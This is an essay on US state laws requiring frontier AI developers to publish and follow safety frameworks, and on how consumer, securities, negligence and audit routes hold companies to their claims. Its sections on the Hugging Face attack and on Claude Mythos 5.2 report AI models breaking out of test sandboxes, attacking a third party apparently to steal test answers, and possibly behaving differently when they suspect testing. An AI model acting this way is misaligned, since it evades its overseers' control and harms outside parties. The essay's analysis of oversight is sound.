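Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports voluntarily, but California law now makes some disclosure mandatory. Since January 1, 2026, the state has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about the risks from their models. A similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models.

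### The case for disclosure

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and brought together experts to advise on rules for AI. They included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*.

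*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) summarizes a report that the experts published in June 2025. They found that developers do not always volunteer information about their security, their testing before release, or the effects of their models after release. They argued that requiring outsiders to evaluate the models would give companies a reason to make them safer. They also wanted rules that matched the risk and did not hold back innovation.

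Anthropic made a similar case a month later in a proposal called *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of each model's tests, and a law against lying about compliance. Anthropic argued that testing methods go out of date within months, so detailed standards written into law could soon be the wrong ones. Publication would also give lawmakers evidence about whether to go further. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, because it already published such documents and some of its competitors published less.

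This is a good argument for starting with disclosure while nobody knows what the right standard is, but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, because publishing a risk does not remove it. California's legislature acknowledged this in its law's opening findings, where it wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### Who must comply in California

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law adopts key elements of the experts' report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It does not adopt all of them, because developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire any.

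*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Only large developers must write a framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without a framework. It would still have to publish some basic facts at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up ignored these duties.

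The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

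A developer can leave out the risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore cannot drop a weapons risk from its assessment just because a rival's model already gives the same help. It can still argue in its framework that the extra risk is small enough to accept.

### What developers must publish and report

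A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests for them, chooses safeguards, reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, protects unreleased weights from theft, and makes sure that staff follow the framework. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

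When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can publish these summaries in a model card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

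A company that keeps a model in-house has no such duty to the public. It must instead send summaries of the risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California exempts these summaries from its public records law. So if the company in the opening case kept its model for its own staff, a few officials might learn of the danger, but the customers, investors and voters whose pressure is supposed to make disclosure work would not.

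Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering them:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

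If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Incident reports are confidential too, but the office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

Because officials and the public depend heavily on what companies report, the act also protects some employees who could contradict those reports. A developer may not silence or punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. In a lawsuit, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers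 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

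### The duty to follow a self-written framework

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Under the section on penalties, a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined.

On the scale of four demands, California's law therefore reaches the third level, which requires a developer to follow its own rules. The law makes the safety framework legally binding, unlike any earlier voluntary commitment. But the state enforces a framework that the developer wrote and may change without anyone's approval. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the law sets no standard for judging that justification.

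The company in the opening case breaks the law if it leaves its published rule in place but releases its model without the protections it promised. It probably doesn't break the law if it first weakens the rule, releases the model and publishes an honest explanation within 30 days.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might find several in one release. Even then, an official finding that a company broke its safety rules might hurt it more than the fines.

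### Two developers with equally risky models

Suppose developer A promises not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until outside testers have spent 500 hours failing to get past its safeguards. Developer B promises to use safeguards that it considers appropriate to the risk. Both train equally dangerous models and protect them with the same safeguards, which the testers get past after 300 hours. Both companies release their models anyway and report the result truthfully.

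Developer A has broken its framework and could be fined. Developer B has not, as long as it really did consider its safeguards appropriate. Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only the company that made the more useful promise is in legal trouble. A company lawyer would therefore advise replacing specific commitments such as "500 hours" with vague ones such as "appropriate".

The law limits how far a company can take that advice, but these limits don't specify how good its safeguards must be. Developer B has to address all ten topics, and the Attorney General could argue that a framework with nothing definite about thresholds does not describe how the company sets them. Developer B's release report must include its test results, so readers can see that its safeguards failed after 300 hours. If its staff had concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, calling them appropriate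 would be misleading.

Developer A can also lower its figure to 250 hours before release if it justifies the change. The law then treats both companies alike. This weakens the incentive to be vague, since a company risks little by making a precise promise it can withdraw. But being able to withdraw a promise also makes it less useful to everyone else.

It is hard to tell whether companies have responded in this way. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and Karnofsky's account of them does not depend on the law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest *AI Safety Index* found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition could explain that just as well as fear of a $1 million fine.

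### How New York's RAISE Act changed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers A and B could both have broken that rule, because a court would have judged the model's danger regardless of what the framework promised. But neither company could have known beforehand exactly what a court would find unreasonable.

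Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. They also dropped a condition that had limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train.

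The amended text published by the New York State Senate no longer bars the release of unreasonably risky models. To build, release or run a frontier model in the state, a large developer only has to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus anything else the regulator asks for. A company that doesn't file can be charged $1,000 a day.

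New York's law otherwise matches California's in its definition of catastrophic risk, its ten topics, its ban on misleading statements and its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Developers also have the same 30 days to publish and justify a change. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What a framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
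| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risk | Three months, or a reasonable alternative that the developer sets | Three months, or a reasonable alternative that the regulator accepts |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
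| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in this act |
| New disclosure rules | Mostly need another law | The regulator can add some itself |

The words "in detail" matter most for developer B. A promise to use appropriate safeguards might count as describing an approach, but is hard to call a detailed account of how the company handles the risk. Once New York's law is in force, its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, could also demand more information from a vague developer without waiting for the legislature. Even with those details, the developer's framework could still be weak.

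### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a framework came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model that the company treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

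The argument is about one row of a table in the framework. For a model rated High for hacking, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use. They should, for example, prevent a model from hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The requirement is unconditional, but the column beside it, which explains the danger, refers to models that also have *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might get past the company's own controls.

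OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which came out with the model. It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading fits the explanation of the danger, but the Midas Project's is the more natural reading of the requirement. AI Lab Watch's critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise describes hacking as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

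Whether OpenAI complied depends largely on which reading is right. If the requirement applied, OpenAI probably had not met it, because it was monitoring its internal models only after they had acted, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue.

OpenAI's case has a weakness even on its own reading, because it was cautious about only one half of its test. It rated the new model High for hacking because it could not rule out that ability, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

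If OpenAI made an honest mistake, its good faith may not excuse the company. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Good faith would probably affect only the size of the fine. A court might, however, be reluctant to punish a company for a sensible reading of its own unclear document. But if it accepted that defence too readily, companies could leave a rule unclear and decide what it meant only when they needed to release a model.

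The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

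### Separate frameworks for the law

Some companies responded to SB 53 by writing a second document. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and continued to describe its existing Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The new document covers cyberattacks, so the law made Anthropic write down its approach to a danger that its main policy had left out. OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

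A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The law has its own definitions and list of topics, and the company may want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. But this arrangement also lets a company make only cautious promises in the document that the state can enforce and put its ambitious ones in the other.

Whether this works is uncertain. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy can fit that definition whatever the company calls it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reportedly based its defence on what the Preparedness Framework meant, not on whether the law covered it. The ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to be following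 its voluntary policy could still be fined.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

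Calvin and Johnston argued that this meant one of the models had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026). If they were right, the framework's rule on halting development applied, and SB 53 required OpenAI to follow it. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. Because OpenAI itself decides when a model is Critical, the state would have difficulty proving a violation unless it could show that the company's decision was unreasonable or dishonest.

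The duty to report incidents may not have applied either. KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was injured and the models were in a safety test. But the fourth kind of incident in the law, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no injury. It excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. It is harder to say whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply broke through its controls, and a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models should not depend on that distinction.

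OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, a panel advising Newsom recommended broader incident reporting, within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The panel also recommended making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. All of these are still proposals.

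Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both based on laws much older than SB 53. Bonta may have used these laws because SB 53 provides only for a fine, and he is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models.

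## How other law can hold a company to its published statements

A developer that publishes safety claims may have to answer for them under laws much older than SB 53. Consumers, investors and people its models injure can have grounds to sue, and officials can sometimes negotiate enforceable promises. The table compares four routes.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can get | How a company limits its exposure |
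|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Federal and state officials, and often consumers | A claim likely to mislead people about something that matters to them | Court orders, penalties, repayment | States aims instead of promises |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal regulator | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, sometimes with intent | Damages, penalties | Gives detailed warnings |
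| Negligence | Injured people | Careless conduct that caused the injury | Damages | Follows good practice and keeps records |
| Negotiated undertaking | The officials who negotiated it | A broken term | An order to comply | Bargains for loose terms |

### Consumer deception

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove the company meant to deceive. Only the commission can enforce this federal law. But every state has a similar law that its attorney general enforces, and most of these state laws also let consumers sue.

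False claims about the present are the easiest to challenge. If a company says it monitors all its models and it doesn't, its good intentions are no defence. A broken promise is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. In many privacy cases, the commission has dealt with this by treating a published policy as a description of what the company does now. A safety framework could mislead people in the same way if it stayed on a company's website after managers had stopped following it.

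"We aim to" is legally safer for a company than "we will" because it describes a goal rather than making a promise. Suppose one company writes "we will have outsiders test every model before release", another writes that it aims to, and both release an untested model. The first company has contradicted its own statement. A regulator pursuing the second would have to show that it never had that aim, perhaps because it had set aside no staff or money for testing. Courts also tend to dismiss broad claims such as "safety comes first" as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on.

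Anthropic's wording now carries less legal risk. In 2025 the company still called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whereas its Roadmap contains only nonbinding goals. Anthropic also limited its exposure by withdrawing the promise before breaking it, though withdrawal does not excuse a claim that has already misled someone.

The claim must also matter to consumers. Parents choosing a chatbot care whether it is safe for children, but few customers read a company's threshold for biological weapons. Consumer law therefore fits claims about everyday product safety better than it fits most of a safety framework.

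The lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 are mainly about everyday safety. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also accuse the company of misleading users about whether its safety testing was adequate.

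OpenAI replied that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that no system is perfect, and the company offered to work with states on "realistic" industry-wide policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Saying that no system is perfect helps OpenAI only if it never led parents to expect more safety than its tests supported. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

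The possible penalties are large. The states want fines, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users whom ChatGPT harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each misled user as one violation, 100,000 users would bring the maximum to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

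The eight states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This would be an unusual remedy for deception, because correcting a misleading claim is usually enough. The states' other main claim, public nuisance, is a better basis for the demand because it concerns the danger to the public, not what OpenAI said about it. But a judge who granted the demand on that basis would be setting a new standard for OpenAI rather than enforcing the company's published statements.

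California's suit over the Hugging Face attack tests consumer law on claims much closer to those in a safety framework. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. The office also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of the assurances described how OpenAI already worked, so the state can try to prove them false without showing that OpenAI made a promise in bad faith.

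Pusateri responded that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but other companies' troubles wouldn't make OpenAI's statements accurate if it overstated its oversight.

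### Securities law

Anthropic now also has to answer to public shareholders. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe the main risks to the investment in a filing. Anthropic published its filing on October 26. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

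People who bought shares under this filing can sue Anthropic if the filing contained a materially false or misleading statement. They don't have to prove that the company knew about it, and their damages depend mainly on how far the share price fell because of it. Investors who sue over statements made elsewhere, such as in a Risk Report or an essay by the chief executive, must usually prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can seek penalties without proving that any investor lost money.

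A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If a safety failure would halve that value, a 1% chance of failure is an expected loss of $6.5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. A 10% chance is an expected loss of 5%. The Court set no numerical cut-off, but an investor would have more reason to care about the 10% chance.

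Safety can also matter to investors for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a draft of its IPO filing that new models drive its revenue. Overstating how close a model is to safe release could therefore mislead investors about future sales. In a similar case from aviation, Boeing agreed in 2022 to pay $200 million, without admitting or denying the charges, after the regulator accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft.

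Companies have more protection when they talk about the future. A 1995 act of Congress shields many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. The act doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first public offering, so Anthropic can rely on it more easily for later forecasts than for those in its October filing. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a first offering if specific warnings accompanied it.

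None of this protects a false statement about the present. Opinions get partial protection. Under *Omnicare* (2015), another Supreme Court decision, a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in such a filing can be liable if it doesn't believe that, or if it leaves out facts a reasonable investor would expect to know about the basis for its belief. Anthropic gave little assurance. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it wrote that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee adequate safeguards.

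Even a warning can mislead if it describes a past failure as something that might happen. Anthropic warned that someone might inadvertently disable its safeguards, and its August Risk Report had already disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for dangerous requests. If Anthropic had kept the gap secret, investors might have argued that the warning concealed a real failure, but they would struggle to show that it misled them when the gap was already public. Disclosing failures, as a company's voluntary policy requires, can therefore help protect it from claims under securities law.

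But securities law doesn't require a company to reduce the dangers it discloses, and it covers only investors' losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. If he is right, shareholders would find it hard to argue later that the company had promised them a unilateral pause.

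An investor could still use employees' public statements as evidence that people inside the company took the danger more seriously than the filing suggested. For example, Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the clarity of the old pause conditions, put the chance that AI could kill humans within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic could reply that this was one employee's opinion about AI in general, and that the company had warned of existential risk anyway.

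OpenAI has no public filing of this kind. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Paypers reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Meanwhile, the law still prohibits it from defrauding the private investors who buy its shares.

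### Negligence

Someone injured by a model may be able to sue its developer for negligence. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and caused the injury by breaching it. Courts often look at what others in the industry do, but they can find that a whole industry is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost cargo and had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

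Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its chance. Suppose that waiting three months would cost the company in the opening case $500 million and would reduce the chance of a $20 billion cyberattack from 5% to 1%. Waiting would prevent an expected loss of $800 million, so releasing the model immediately is careless. But if the rival's model would enable most of the same attacks, waiting might reduce the chance by only one percentage point. It would then prevent an expected loss of $200 million, and the company could argue that releasing the model immediately was reasonable.

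Courts rarely have exact figures to work from, so written standards matter. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which injured people can then use in negligence suits. For example, if most frontier developers have outsiders try to break their safeguards before release, a jury may ask why the company being sued didn't.

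The company's own framework can also be evidence. If criminals used the model in the opening case to shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients could use the framework to show that the company had foreseen such an attack and had considered stronger protection necessary. In most states, breaking an internal rule is evidence of carelessness but not conclusive proof, partly because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. The patients would still have to prove that the missing protection would have prevented their injuries, and the company might answer that the criminals would have used another model.

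Negligence law demands competence, because it judges a developer against what a careful member of its profession would do. Ignorance of a danger is no excuse if a careful developer would have looked for it. Unlike the demand for competence in the opening case, negligence law also covers what a developer does with the results of its assessment, so a reckless release can be negligent even if the assessment was careful.

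One objection is that negligence law, like SB 53, discourages detailed promises. An injured person could cite developer A's promise of 500 hours of outside testing against it, but could do little with developer B's promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

In a negligence case, however, the injured person can also use A's promise against B. If other developers test for 500 hours and experts think that is sensible, B has to explain why it did less. Vagueness protects B only if other companies are vague too. That could happen, since several large developers have weakened their promises to pause, and Wildeford notes that companies can withdraw voluntary commitments whenever they like. Under the tugboat case, courts could still find the whole industry careless, but without a common practice for comparison, they would rely more on expert witnesses who disagree.

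Kierans and colleagues add that good records can help a careful company defend itself. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough documentation of governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability. This applies best to a company whose records show that it acted on its concerns. If engineers asked in a memo for three more months and the release went ahead the next day, the memo would help the other side. Kierans and colleagues also suggest certifying companies that follow rigorous practices and capping their liability as an incentive. A cap would make detailed promises less risky for companies, but it could leave victims of a large disaster without full compensation.

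Negligence law has a more basic weakness when the harm could be catastrophic. Courts normally award damages after an injury, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand, but liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt it adds no further deterrent.

### Undertakings negotiated with one company

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained promises from OpenAI without having to prove deception or injury. OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, as the Florida Attorney General's Office notes in its suit. Both attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so they could have gone to court to oppose the plan.

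On October 28, 2025, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritized safety and stayed in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under the terms with the two states, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

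These terms are stronger than a voluntary framework in that OpenAI can't rewrite them at will. If it broke one, the officials could ask a court to make it comply, without waiting for an injury. Members of the public who thought OpenAI had broken a term would generally have to persuade an attorney general to act.

But the terms mostly govern who decides and for what reasons, not how safe a model must be. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity, and directors could sincerely believe that they serve that mission by releasing a risky model before a careless rival does. It would be difficult to prove that they were really thinking about profit. The safety committee is also part of OpenAI, so its power to stop a release depends on whether its members are willing to use it.

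Just over a year after the 2025 undertakings, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of prioritizing growth over safety. The title page of his complaint does not cite the undertakings, perhaps because he found other laws easier to use or wanted the penalties they carry.

Few developers will need an attorney general's consent to reorganize a charity, but officials can also negotiate commitments when they settle a lawsuit. Facebook, for example, accepted a Federal Trade Commission order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. The October suits could end in similar orders that turn OpenAI's safety claims into specific duties, with large penalties for breaking them.

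Such an order would still bind only OpenAI. When Texas brought a separate deception suit, OpenAI said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but an order that makes one developer wait would leave its rivals free to proceed.

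## How outsiders can check what a company discloses

A law against false safety claims works only if someone can find out that a claim is false. Customers and investors usually can't, because the company holds the model, the test results and the records of how its staff interpreted them. Employees sometimes can, and California protects some of those who report a danger. But employees may not notice a careless mistake in another team's work. Outside auditors and testers can catch some of what employees miss if the company gives them enough access.

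### From an internal test to a published claim

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The model could solve most of these only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

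A claim like this can go wrong at several stages before publication. The company chooses the tests, and readers don't know which ones it decided not to run. This test was demanding, but an easy test would also have produced a low number.

The company then interprets the results. The fall from 39% to 3.1% might mean that Mythos 5.2 is safer, or that it is better at noticing tests. Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In assessing another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on a belief that the model was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. That belief may be correct, but test scores alone can't support it, because it is a judgement about whether to trust the tests.

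Redaction can hide a weak argument. Anthropic allows itself to cut material from its public Risk Reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to obey the law. These are good reasons, but the details that would help a rival or an attacker are often the ones an expert needs to judge whether a safeguard works.

The company may also say nothing about a model that only its staff use. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a system called Model 3, and Anthropic also had a Model 4 in-house. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of such a model starts only once Anthropic judges the model significantly riskier than earlier ones, so a company that took three months to decide could publish nothing for four months.

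### The audit that Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It repeats most of what California and New York require, but only Illinois adds an independent audit, as the law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before this requirement applies.

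The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, which includes a requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The auditor must also describe and explain any material departure from the rules, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its rules. The act's text limits the audit to that section, which excludes the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although Skadden describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

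A framework has to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release, so an auditor can check that the review took place. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Developers A and B both had safeguards that failed after 300 hours of outside testing. A had promised that its safeguards would withstand 500 hours, so an auditor who read the test logs would quickly see that it had broken its promise. B had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, so the auditor would look for evidence that B's staff had considered them appropriate, and might find it in a single memo. An audit therefore makes A's precise promise much easier to enforce but B's vague one only slightly easier, which gives company lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises.

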